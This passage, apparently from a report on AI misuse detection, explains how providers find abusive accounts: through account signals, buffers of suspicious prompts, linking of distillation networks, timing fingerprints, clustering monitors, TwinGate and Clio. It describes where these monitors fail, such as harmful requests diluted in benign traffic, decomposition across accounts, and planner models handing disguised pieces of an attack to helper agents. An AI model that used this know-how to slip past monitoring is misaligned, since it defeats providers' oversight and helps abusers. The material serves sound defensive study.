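Summaries are also useful for studying accounts after a ban. Guru and colleagues summarized the activity of each of the 832 accounts in their study of cyber misuse, 80% of which had misused Claude Code. They then extracted 13,873 observations of attack techniques from the summaries. Only 54 accounts appeared to use Claude to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. The true number could be higher, because they could not count techniques that the summaries left out.

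## Signals from an account's behaviour and history

Classifiers, session monitors and summaries work from text. A provider can also look at the account that sends the text: who opened it, how its owner pays, where its requests come from, and how its use changes over time. Most of this data remains available under zero data retention. Each signal is weak by itself because most accounts that look odd belong to honest people.

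### Six kinds of signal

Providers give few details about the signals they use, presumably because abusers would study them. OpenAI writes in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that it uses "a variety of signals" to assess an account's overall potential for misuse. For cybersecurity, it gives the example of repeated attempts to combine several software weaknesses into one attack. The table gives an invented example of each main kind of signal and an innocent explanation for it.

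| Signal | Suspicious example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | The company's name is in no business register | The founders registered it last week |
| Network location | Requests come from a country where the provider doesn't sell access | An employee is traveling |
| Volume and timing | Requests arrive at a steady rate all night | The customer runs a scheduled job |
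| Mix of tools | A customer-service agent starts using network scanners | The customer has launched an IT support product |
| Share of exchanges flagged or refused | The model refuses a third of requests | The customer tests its clients' security |
| Change from the account's own past | Traffic is ten times the usual level | A newspaper has reviewed the customer's app |

Identity checks are the best documented of these signals. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask customers to verify their business, their identity or both before they can use certain models and features. It may check a business's details against official registration or tax records and screen it for risk. Individuals photograph an original government ID and may have to take a selfie. Anthropic requires a similar check, run by an outside company, Persona, for some Claude capabilities, according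 to Mobile ID World's *Anthropic Adds Mobile ID Verification for Claude via Persona*.

These checks don't show what a customer intends to do, and a customer who fails OpenAI's verification keeps the access they already had. The checks may be most useful for making extra accounts harder to get. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organization, and Anthropic allows at most three Claude accounts per phone number.

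Location is a weaker signal on an API than on a chatbot, because the network address usually belongs to the customer's server. However, Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* lists creating an account from an unsupported location among the reasons Anthropic may ban it after verification.

Anthropic also looks for unusual spikes in activity by comparing accounts with typical usage patterns. Agents make this harder, since one agent can send hundreds of requests in an hour and then nothing for a day. A threshold based on chatbot traffic would flag many agents. Comparing an account with its own history works better, but this isn't possible for new accounts.

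### How weak signals add up

A likelihood ratio expresses how strongly a signal points to abuse. It is the share of abusive accounts that show the signal, divided by the share of honest accounts that show it. If the signals are independent, a provider can combine them by multiplication:

odds after = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Suppose one account in 1,000 is abusive, and a provider tracks four signals with these invented rates:

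| Signal | Abusive accounts | Honest accounts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in the past month | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Network address and billing address in different countries | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| More than 5% of exchanges refused | 40% | 2% | 20 |
| Sudden spike in volume | 40% | 10% | 4 |

The odds start at 1 to 999. For an account with all four signals, the ratios multiply to 480, so the odds become 480 to 999, a probability of 32%. That justifies a closer look but not a ban, since about two in three such accounts would be honest.

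Even the 32% probability is too high if the signals are correlated, because treating them as independent counts some of the evidence twice. Suppose many customers' software automatically resends any request that the model refuses. Refusals then cause spikes, so among honest accounts with many refusals, perhaps 32% also have a spike, compared with 10% of honest accounts overall. If the figure for abusive accounts stays at 40%, the spike's ratio falls from 4 to 40/32, or 1.25. The four ratios then multiply to 150, and the probability falls to 13%.

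A statistical model can learn these overlaps from past cases. However, those cases include only abusers who were caught, so the model will probably give too little weight to the signals that less conspicuous abusers produce.

The absence of a signal lowers the estimated probability of abuse, which helps multi-step abusers avoid detection. If every request looks harmless, the model refuses few of them. In the example, the absence of refusals has a likelihood ratio of 60/98, or 0.61. An abuser who shows the other three signals but no refusals gets an abuse probability of only 1.4%.

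### The 30 most suspicious prompts

A provider can also use the content of an account's past requests to detect violations. Brown and colleagues tested this with questions generated by a method called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. GPT-4.1 rewrote multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity into more dangerous ones. They kept a question only if several capable models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained Claude model refused it, and weak open-weight models usually got it wrong. About 1% passed, leaving 50 questions in biology and some in cybersecurity.

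The filter for difficulty matters because an attacker gains nothing by asking a guarded model a question that an unguarded one can answer. On the biology questions, attackers who asked GPT-5 directly got 1.3% right. The best of four jailbreak methods raised this to 18.7%, and decomposition raised it to 50.6%. Decomposition had no such advantage on models that refuse less. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, the best jailbreaks reached 88.7% and decomposition reached 82.0%.

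To test detection, Brown and colleagues counted prompts made from the new questions as harmful and prompts made from the originals as harmless. After they trained Llama Guard 3 on a fifth of the prompts, its AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.76 on decomposed prompts and from 0.71 to 0.89 on jailbreaks. This setup favored the defender, because the same model wrote the training and test attacks. Even so, the trained classifier did only a little better on decomposed prompts than the untrained one had on jailbreaks.

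The served models still refused more than half of the split-up requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 42% of them and GPT-5 only 48%. An account that sent nothing else would therefore have a refusal rate that few honest accounts would match. But if the account mixed these requests with enough ordinary traffic, they would barely affect its overall refusal rate.

The simplest way to use a user's history is to have a model read the most recent prompts together. This works well when much of the recent traffic is harmful, but it fails when harmful prompts are rare. If 20 of a user's 400 prompts are harmful and evenly mixed in, the last 30 contain on average

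30 × 20/400 = 1.5

harmful prompts. About one time in five, they contain none.

Brown and colleagues instead score every prompt with the trained Llama Guard and keep each user's 30 most suspicious prompts in a buffer, however old they are. At each new request, a second model reads the buffer, ordered from most to least suspicious, and classifies the user as harmful or not. The system refuses all further requests from users it flags.

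A perfect scorer would put all 20 harmful prompts in the buffer. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a scorer with an AUC of 0.76 would put in about six, four times as many as the recent window holds. The untrained classifier, with an AUC of 0.60, would put in about three harmful prompts, so most of the benefit depends on training the scorer.

The buffer's benefit depended heavily on the second model. With the trained Llama Guard, an 8-billion-parameter model, AUC rose only from 0.76 on single prompts to 0.79 on users. With Llama-3-70B, a general model nearly nine times larger, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model was worse at judging prompts one at a time but much better at judging 30 together. Both models date from 2024, so a current model would probably do better.

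An AUC of 0.86 is still far too low to ban people automatically. Under the same bell-curve assumption, it corresponds to a recall of about 21% at a 1% false-positive rate. If one user in 1,000 is abusive, only about 2% of flags would be correct. Still, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of 21, about the same as the refusal signal in the example above. A provider shouldn't multiply the two ratios, because the prompts that fill the buffer are probably also the ones that the model refuses.

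Harmless traffic around the harmful requests still lowers precision for every classifier that Brown and colleagues tested. A longer history contains more harmless prompts that happen to score highly and take up space in the buffer.

The simulated users also differ from real ones in ways that affect the results. The harmless users ask only about subjects related to hazards, so they are harder to recognise as harmless than most real customers. The harmful users are random mixtures of prompts, and if a user has hundreds of harmful prompts, these must come from many different questions. The second model could therefore succeed by detecting a large number of alarming questions, without identifying the user's goal.

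This matters for abuse made up entirely of ordinary steps. A cover letter under a false name would get a low score and never enter the buffer, so the second model couldn't connect it with the interview answers. The buffer helps recover prompts from a long history only if each one looks suspicious on its own.

### One key, thousands of people

The buffer needs a separate history for each user, but a single API account may represent a whole company and all its customers. Suppose an app sends 100,000 requests a day and the model refuses 1% of them. A new end user then sends 200 requests, and the model refuses half of them. That user's refusal rate is 50%, but the account's rate rises only from 1% to 1.1%, which nobody would notice.

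Treating the account as one user also causes false positives. A buffer for the whole account would collect the most alarming prompts from thousands of unrelated people, and a model that processes them together could easily misclassify them as one person's plan.

End-user identifiers, such as OpenAI's optional safety identifier, solve much of this problem when customers supply them. OpenAI lets customers send a session ID for people who haven't logged in, but the person's history then starts over with each session. Customers must also send the identifier separately to each API and for each session of OpenAI's Realtime API, so a mistake in one integration can split a person's record.

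Anthropic accepts end-user identifiers too. According to its *API Safeguards Tools*, sending them is optional but lets the company "more precisely pinpoint violations". Intermediaries can also pass identifiers along. The documentation for Vercel's gateway, which forwards requests to model providers, shows developers how to attach an identifier to each request.

An abusive customer can send a new end-user identifier with every request, or none. Identifiers therefore help a provider find an abusive user of a legitimate customer's product, but when the abuser is the account's only user, the provider has to judge the account as a whole.

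Honest customers have a strong incentive to send user identifiers. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, a customer that sends no identifiers may temporarily lose access to the affected models for its entire organization. If the customer does send them, OpenAI may cut off only the user responsible, after human review and warnings.

### Stolen keys

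Someone who steals an API key inherits the owner's verified identity, payment record and clean history, along with any exemptions from safeguards. Suppose the provider in the example above estimates that only one in 100,000 long-standing, verified customers is abusive, far below the average for all customers. If such an account shows the address mismatch, the refusals and the spike, the ratios multiply to 160, but the probability of abuse is still only 0.16%. A new account with the same traffic would look far more suspicious.

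Anthropic writes that stolen enterprise credentials are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behavior. The most informative comparison is with the account's own past behavior. A provider could keep a separate score for how likely it is that someone other than the owner is using a key, based on new network addresses, unfamiliar tools and requests at unusual hours. The owner's good reputation shouldn't lower that score, because it doesn't show who is using the key now.

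The owner of a stolen key usually keeps using it, so the account's averages may barely change. The provider is more likely to detect the theft if it groups the traffic by address or set of tools and looks for a new stream alongside the old one. But legitimate changes can look the same. A customer that moves to a new hosting company may change its addresses, request timing and software on the same day, and a scoring system that treats these as independent signals would badly overstate the risk.

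Some controls limit what a stolen key can do, so the provider depends less on noticing the theft. OpenAI tells customers of GPT-6 Cyber, its specialized security model, to set up an allowlist of network addresses before they send any requests. A stolen key then shouldn't work from the thief's own computer, but the allowlist won't help if the thief controls a machine on the customer's network.

Since June 2026, OpenAI has also required stronger login security for individuals who use its most permissive cyber models through its vetted-access program. Organizations can instead attest that their own login systems resist phishing. These measures protect against account takeover, but they do less to protect an API key that a programmer accidentally publishes with code, because software can use the key without logging in.

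### From closer checks to a ban

A risk score of 13% would be a poor reason to close an account, but it could justify a milder response. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a stricter refusal setting for accounts it considers higher-risk in cybersecurity. With this setting, the model refuses most requests that have both harmful and legitimate uses. A customer wrongly classed as higher-risk loses some help but can still use the service.

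Another mild response, described in OpenAI's *Safety checks*, is to delay replies to a suspected user. OpenAI holds back the streamed text while it runs additional checks and releases it only if the text passes. This lets the company run more compute-intensive checks in real time on a small number of users, and act on an account's history before any further harm occurs.

When a customer repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5 or later models, OpenAI returns an error and emails the customer a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the customer's access to the model. A week gives an honest company time to find the user responsible, but it would also give an abuser time to finish a short attack, so the provider has to rely on blocking individual requests during that week. OpenAI adds such blocks to its cybersecurity checks for customers with zero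 data retention.

When OpenAI is highly confident that an end user has violated its policy, it blocks that user's identifier from its models altogether. It currently cannot unblock identifiers, so a false positive could shut an innocent person out of a product unless the customer assigns them a new one. A new identifier could also let an abuser back in, and OpenAI asks customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

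Google says it enforces its policies against projects and accounts. If a Gemini API project consistently looks suspicious, authorized staff may review it. Google may then email the customer, limit usage or suspend access temporarily. For serious violations, it may permanently close access to the Gemini API and other Google services, so a customer could lose far more than its AI features. Google Cloud also says it may contact a customer for clarification, and may suspend access to its cloud services if the abuse is severe or continues.

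Suspending an account can cut off users who have done nothing wrong, whether or not the flag was correct. In a forum post titled *Production Outage (5,000+ Users Impacted)*, sanjay_kinta (2026) reports that an automated suspension over an unrestricted Gemini API key took down a financial app with more than 5,000 users. The developer called the flag a false positive, but the post gives only one side of the dispute, and an unrestricted key is a real security risk.

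Anthropic advises API customers to warn, slow down or suspend their own users who repeatedly violate its policy. It also provides an appeal form for people who think it banned them wrongly. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" because the same cybersecurity work can help attackers or defenders, and it directs legitimate security professionals to its vetted-access programs.

A ban also works only until the abuser gets another account. Brown and colleagues point out that opening each new account takes time and may require a new payment method and new identity documents. They also suggest that switching between accounts could create unusual patterns that a provider can detect.

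## Linking activity spread over many accounts

To find abuse spread over many accounts, a provider has to work out which accounts belong together. It can look for traces the accounts share, such as a payment card, a network address, a pattern of request timing or a prompt template. It can also compare what the requests are about. Shared traces have exposed some very large operations. Comparing content is less reliable, but it may be the only option when an abuser has left no other trace.

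### Networks that copied Claude

The best-documented cases are covert campaigns to distill Claude, which means training rival models on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed three such campaigns to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Together, the campaigns sent over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. A busy coding agent could send that many in a day.

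Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which resell access using networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 of these accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Anthropic linked the accounts in DeepSeek's campaign by their synchronized traffic, identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which suggested that software was distributing the work among them. To identify the companies behind the accounts, Anthropic also used network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other firms that had seen the same actors. Moonshot's accounts were harder to recognize as one operation because they varied in type and access route.

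Shared prompt templates also linked accounts. In Anthropic's example, a prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its insights on real data. One such request is unremarkable, but Anthropic recognized a campaign when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Anthropic says it has built classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting systems" that look for huge volumes of requests concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that closely matches what is valuable for training a model. The systems also look for prompts that make Claude write out its reasoning, which is especially useful training data. Anthropic doesn't publish which measurements make up a fingerprint or how often fingerprints match innocent customers.

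Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports much larger figures. Anthropic had by then disrupted further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The report attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone between May and July, though some of the increase since February may come from better detection. The table shows how differently three of the campaigns spread their traffic.

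| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million in a day | over 3,500 | about 860 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 in 20 days | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, relaying its customers' requests | almost 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 | about 6 |

A volume threshold might catch Alibaba's accounts, but an account that sends six requests a day looks like a casual user's. Moonshot's relayed requests came from real customers who thought they were using Moonshot's own model, so the content of those requests would not have helped much either. For traffic like this, the traces that accounts share are almost the only evidence linking them.

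Banning the accounts a provider has found may only move the traffic to other accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly switched to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organization so that it can act against the whole operation.

By October, according to early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. A Chinese news report, 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, adds that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack. Linking accounts probably explains only part of the drop, because Anthropic also introduced a classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. According to 许, that classifier has a false-positive rate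 below 0.1%, but this figure doesn't apply to the account bans.

### How much a shared trace proves

A shared trace is strong evidence that accounts are linked only if few unrelated accounts have it. Suppose a provider has identified one account in a fraudulent network of 100. All 100 accounts use the same VPN address, but so do 4,900 honest ones. If the provider banned every account at that address, only 2% of the bans would be correct.

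Now suppose that all 100 fraudulent accounts also use the same prompt template, as do 1% of the honest accounts. Requiring both traces leaves 49 honest accounts, and precision rises to 67%. If all 100 were also created in the same week, along with 10% of the honest accounts, requiring all three traces leaves about five honest accounts and raises precision to 95%.

Correlated traces are weaker evidence than independent ones, as with other account signals. If 20% of the 4,900 honest accounts at that address used the template because they ran the same agent framework, 980 of them would remain after the second step, and precision would be 9%.

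Even when a provider links accounts correctly, their requests may come from different people. Anthropic traced one account to proxies shared with a group of accounts it had already banned, but the account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If a provider combined all the requests from such a network into one history, ordinary customers could look like participants in a single plan.

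### Accounts that take turns

*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) shows how a provider can detect the software that decides which account sends each request. The method uses the time each request arrives and the time its answer finishes.

Suppose eight copies of a script share 40 API keys. Each copy waits for its answer before sending another request, so about eight keys are busy at any moment. Individual keys start and stop, but the total barely changes. If 40 independent users were each busy a fifth of the time, the total would also average eight, but it would typically vary by about 2.5 in either direction. Khilar measures the difference with the ratio

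*R* = Var(*X*₁ + … + *X*ₘ) / (Var(*X*₁) + … + Var(*X*ₘ))

where *X*ᵢ is the number of requests in progress on key *i*, *m* is the number of keys, and Var is the variance over time. Independent keys give an *R* of about 1. Keys that take turns give a lower value, because when one becomes busy another tends to become idle.

A provider can also estimate how many copies of the script are running. If a group of accounts sends two requests per second, and each copy needs four seconds to get an answer and send its next request, about eight copies must be running.

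The method works best for extending a list of known accounts. Given 20% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar ranked the rest with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes for several kinds of campaign. The tests used 742 keys on a live system and 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts from a commercial service's logs. Random delays of up to 30 seconds did not hide accounts that took turns, but some other ways of dividing the work cannot be detected from timing.

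The lower end of that range would still produce many false links. Suppose 32 accounts from a campaign are undetected among 3,000 others. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a method with an AUC of 0.92 would flag about 12 of the 32 at a 1% false-positive rate, along with 30 unrelated accounts. The provider would need a second trace before banning any of them.

Searching the commercial logs for planted campaigns failed when no accounts were known beforehand. The method also can't distinguish a fraud network from a company that spreads its own work over several keys. Khilar included a simulated company of this kind, and timing linked its keys just as well.

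The provider could get stronger evidence by randomly delaying the end of some answers by a fraction of a second. If requests from a second account arrive late only after delayed answers to the first account, the same software probably controls both. Coincidence is easy to rule out because the provider chose the delays itself. However, the provider would be deliberately slowing down customers who have done nothing wrong.

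### Unrelated people who ask similar things

The content of requests can identify the first few accounts in a search for linked ones. Khilar (2026) tested this in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* by adding 50 simulated distillation accounts each week to real chatbot conversations. Each account sent about as many requests as an ordinary user. The monitor looked for groups of accounts whose topics differed from normal traffic in the same way. It caught straightforward campaigns in 86 to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that judged each account separately caught essentially none.

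An earlier version of the monitor flagged groups containing only 12 to 31% of the campaign's accounts, but 94 to 100% of the accounts in each group belonged to the campaign. Such a group is a good starting point for finding the rest through timing or payment data.

The difficulty is that honest people also coordinate. A homework deadline sends many students to the same problem, and a company's scripts send the same template from several accounts. Khilar puts a limit on what any content monitor can achieve. Suppose an honest group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of weeks, and the provider tolerates false alarms in at most a share α of weeks. Then

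recall ≤ α/π

If such a group appears in one week in ten and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the monitor can detect the campaign in at most 10% of weeks. Ordinary benchmarking can cause this problem. Honest accounts that tested a model on a standard set of mathematics questions triggered the monitor in 79 to 80% of weeks, about as often as distillation did.

The test conditions also favored the monitor. The campaign's accounts made up 14 to 50% of all accounts in the main tests. Khilar found no detector that had both good recall and an acceptable false-alarm rate when that share was 2.5% or less. A campaign of 50 accounts among 100,000 would make up only 0.05%. However, campaigns that escaped every detector gave the copied model at most 42% of the improvement that an easily detected campaign gave it.

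Accounts used for distillation are in some ways easy to link, because they send many similar requests. When agents divide up a break-in, one account may send a request for help reading a log file while another sends one for help with a login script. These requests share a target and a purpose, which ordinary measures of similarity may miss.

### Clustering requests as they arrive

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* describes a system for this harder case. It resembles the buffer of suspicious prompts kept for each account, except that it groups requests by content across all accounts. For each new request, it works as follows:

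1. An ordinary monitor reads the request with the session so far and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model converts the same text into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors.
3. The system compares this vector with the center of every existing cluster and finds the closest. If none is close enough, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the closest one, whose center shifts slightly towards it.
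4. The system stores the request and its score in the cluster's buffer and removes duplicates.
5. If the request is suspicious enough by itself, or the cluster has gathered enough evidence, a second model reads the request together with the most suspicious items in the buffer. It then allows or refuses the request.

The matching rule in the third step is

*j*\* = argmaxⱼ ⟨*e*, *c*ⱼ⟩

where *e* is the request's vector, *c*ⱼ is the center of cluster *j*, and ⟨*e*, *c*ⱼ⟩ measures how similar they are. The request joins cluster *j*\* only if the similarity reaches a threshold, which the researchers tuned.

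The evidence in a cluster is sufficient when at least *k* stored items are individually suspicious and the *k* highest scores add up to more than a second threshold. Suppose *k* is 3, the threshold for the sum is 1.2, and a single request needs a score of 0.8 to trigger the second model. Three accounts with scores of 0.4, 0.45 and 0.5 would not trigger it individually, but their total of 1.35 would.

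The cost of processing one request is

*T* = O(1) + O(*dM* + *M* log *M*) + *qC*

The first term is the ordinary monitor's computation, which the researchers treat as fixed. The second covers comparing a vector of *d* numbers with *M* cluster centers and sorting the results. *C* is the computation the second model needs, and *q* is 1 if the system calls that model and 0 if not. With 1,000 numbers per vector and 10,000 clusters, the comparison takes about 10 million multiplications. Comparing the request with each of a million earlier transcripts would take a billion. Regrouping all the transcripts, as Anthropic's Clio does periodically, would be far too slow to do for every request. The second model runs so rarely that about 99% of requests have almost no extra delay.

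### What clustering caught

To test the system, the researchers built an attack in which one model holds the whole plan and gives disguised pieces of it to helper agents on separate accounts. The planning model, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of a set of difficult security puzzles alone, but solved 37 to 40% of them with GPT-5.2 helpers. An ordinary monitor reliably caught an attack split up within one session, but caught this one only about 20% of the time.

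They then mixed the attacks with harmless conversations, mostly from coding and web agents. In the table, an attack counts as caught if the system refused any of its harmful requests. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
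| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |

At a looser setting, with 100 harmless conversations per attack conversation, clustering reached 85.0% recall at a false-positive rate of 4.30%, while the ordinary monitor needed a rate of 9.01% for the same recall. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* also reports that clustering caught attacks about 30% earlier, which is important because the later steps of a break-in cause most of the damage.

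The improvement is real, but a false-positive rate of 1.47% is far too high for a large provider to refuse requests on this basis. At the hypothetical provider with 10 million sessions a day, the system would interrupt about 147,000 harmless conversations each day. If one conversation in 100,000 were part of an attack, that would be about 1,470 harmless conversations interrupted for every attack conversation, caught or missed.

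Recall would probably be lower too. The researchers found that the advantage of clustering shrinks as harmless traffic grows, presumably because more requests that look suspicious but are harmless compete for places in each cluster's buffer. However, GPT-4.1 mini is an old and inexpensive model, and a current one might make fewer mistakes.

For two months, six red-teamers who could see the system's scores and clusters tried to defeat it. They found that related requests sometimes landed in different clusters, which delayed detection, and that ambiguous items could stay in memory too long and cause false alarms. The researchers changed the system to consider several nearby clusters and to rank the stored evidence better. During the exercise, the system also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people who found a promising approach reused variations of it on other accounts. The researchers acknowledge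 that a determined attacker can still evade the system.

### Linking requests without accounts

The clustering system still has some account information, and its second model looks for evidence from several sessions. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the provider has no reliable information about who sent any request, and its system receives one anonymous stream of text.

TwinGate converts each request into two vectors. An unmodified embedding model produces the first, which represents the request's literal meaning. A second, specially trained model produces a vector intended to represent the goal behind the request. Training pulls together the vectors of requests that came from the same harmful goal, even if the requests have no topic in common, and pushes the vectors of harmless requests away from them. It does not pull harmless requests together, because that would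 crowd normal traffic into a few places close to the harmful groups.

When a new request arrives, TwinGate first looks for an earlier one with nearly the same literal meaning. If it finds one, it repeats the earlier decision, so a common harmless question doesn't become suspicious because many people ask it. If it finds none, it compares the new request's goal vector with those of all stored requests and blocks the new request if any stored vector is close enough.

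TwinGate stopped at least one request for more than 76% of the harmful goals it had not seen in training, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. In a test that required only one match, the first block came on average at request 2.65, after the attacker had received between one and two answers. Requiring three matches lowered recall from 77% to 51%. Sun and colleagues also tested attackers who adapted to the system. These attackers succeeded at most 18% of the time, compared with 99% without any defense.

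TwinGate's false-positive rate is per request, so it can't be compared directly with the 1.47% for clustering, which is per conversation. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.2% per request would produce at least one false positive in about 4% of 20-request sessions. The test data also differ.

TwinGate needs much less computing power. It handled over 1,700 requests per second on four graphics processors, compared with about 200 for guard models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. But one processor with 40 gigabytes of memory held only about 6 million requests, or an hour of traffic at full speed. By merging similar entries, the system kept most of its accuracy with room for only a quarter of the requests, so the same memory might cover four hours. To connect requests sent weeks apart, a provider would need far more storage and would have to keep data derived from every customer's requests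 for all that time. Sun and colleagues cite privacy as a reason not to store vectors indefinitely.

A match in TwinGate also means only that two requests resemble parts of the same plan, and they may come from strangers. If one person asks how old wiring causes fires and another asks how circuits become overloaded, both may be homeowners. Blocking the second could be a mistake that neither of them can explain or correct.

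### Evidence from outside the requests

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) shows that requests alone do not reveal who combines the answers. To do better, a provider has to learn more about the people behind the accounts or restrict what anyone can do with the model. The paper lists reliable identity checks, payment records, reputation, rate limits and restricted tools among the options, and acknowledges that such measures make access harder.

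Identity checks help more when the abuser needs more accounts. If a fraudulent verified account costs $20, a network of 20,000 accounts would cost $400,000, while a group of ten would cost $200. Verification is therefore a much better defense against industrial distillation than against a break-in divided among a few helper agents. It also doesn't keep determined people out for long. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave biology researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was using subscriptions registered to new identities.

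Identity verification can be a heavy burden on honest users. Some have no accepted identity document, and others, such as a journalist investigating a government, have good reasons to stay anonymous. Stored identity documents and face scans are also a target for thieves. Anthropic limits the burden by requiring verification when it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorized resale, though customers whose traffic merely looks unusual will sometimes have to verify too. Sun and colleagues also mention privacy-preserving credentials, which could in principle let people prove that they hold only one account without giving the provider their names. Someone would still have to check their identity before issuing the credential.

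Using payment records to link accounts is less intrusive, because the provider already has them. But proxy networks use virtual and stolen cards, and tracing a stolen card leads to its owner instead of the abuser. Requiring a large deposit would make new accounts more expensive for abusers, but students and small companies might not be able to afford it.

Scoped permissions limit what an account can do, so the provider doesn't have to know which accounts belong together. For example, the provider could let a security agent scan only networks that the customer has proved it controls. Ten accounts would then be no more useful than one for attacking someone else's network. This is probably the most promising of these measures against abuse by agents, but the provider must control the tools, and most agents' tools run on the customer's machines. Security firms would also have to tell the provider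 who their clients are.

On some of its latest models, Anthropic protects Claude's reasoning by preventing API accounts opened after August 31 from editing the conversation that precedes it. The change reportedly required some developers to update their software.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes a way to weaken distillation without identifying anyone. A model normally samples each answer at random from many possible ones. The method coordinates this randomness across accounts, so that each user still gets normal answers but answers collected from many accounts are less useful for training. It does not help against fraud or break-ins, where the abuser needs only a few good answers.

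Even perfect linking within one company would miss activity at other companies. According to the news site MeriTalk, US security agencies said distillers had spread their activity over several model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to make it harder to detect. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Sharing a network address reveals much less than sharing a customer's prompts, but if a company has wrongly linked that address to a violation, several companies could suspect an innocent customer.

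## Aggregate usage analysis without reading individual conversations

Aggregate usage analysis begins with a large sample of ordinary traffic, whereas searches for linked accounts usually begin with an account or a request that already looks suspicious. Software groups the conversations, and staff look through the groups for abuse that nobody had thought to search for. The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic runs on its own traffic (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). Researchers use a version that hides individual conversations, and a small enforcement team uses another that lets them trace results back to an account.

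### From conversations to a map

Suppose a bakery owner asks Claude to fix the order form on the bakery's website. A small model, originally Claude 3 Haiku, reads the conversation and answers preset questions about it, such as what the user wanted and which language they used. Tamkin and colleagues call these attributes facets. The request facet might be "fix a faulty web form". Ordinary software computes simpler facets, such as the number of turns.

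An embedding model then turns the description of the request into a vector of 768 numbers, so that similar requests get similar vectors. Clio groups the vectors with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It starts with *k* centers, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. This gradually reduces the total

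Σᵢ ‖*e*ᵢ − *c*₍ᵢ₎‖²

where *e*ᵢ is the vector for conversation *i* and *c*₍ᵢ₎ is the center of its cluster. Since *k* can be many thousands, the bakery owner's request would probably end up with other requests to repair web forms.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes a title and a short description for each cluster. It reads 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 closest ones outside it, so that the title reflects what sets the cluster apart. The same model then sorts the clusters into broader categories over several levels. With *B* clusters at the bottom, *T* categories at the top and *L* levels, the size of each level is a fixed fraction of the one below:

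*r* = (*T*/*B*)^(1/(*L* − 1))

With 1,000 clusters, 10 top categories and three levels, *r* is 0.1, so the middle level has 100 categories.

Analysts explore the result as a tree or as a two-dimensional map that places similar clusters close together. They can color the map by another facet, for example to see where Claude refuses most often. Someone browsing the writing category might notice a surprisingly large cluster of formulaic text written for search engines and pass it on for review.

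Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run over 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, of which $45 pays for the small model that reads every conversation. They assume an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation. Agent sessions are much longer. At 100,000 tokens each, a run over the same number of sessions would cost about $2,500 at the same prices, which is still far less than paying people to read them.

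### Four privacy layers

The research version has four layers of protection:

1. The model that summarizes each conversation has instructions to leave out names and other private details.
2. Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or too few conversations.
3. The model that describes each cluster also has instructions to leave out private information.
4. A final model audits the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

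Private information here includes anything that could identify a small group, such as a business with 15 employees. The paper doesn't give the minimum cluster size, but the software developer Simon Willison reports that the team aimed for at least 1,000 users per cluster.

To test the layers, the researchers had a Claude model rate text from 5,000 conversations on a scale from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, the scores that count as private. After the first layer, the share fell to about 1.5%. Almost all of the final cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

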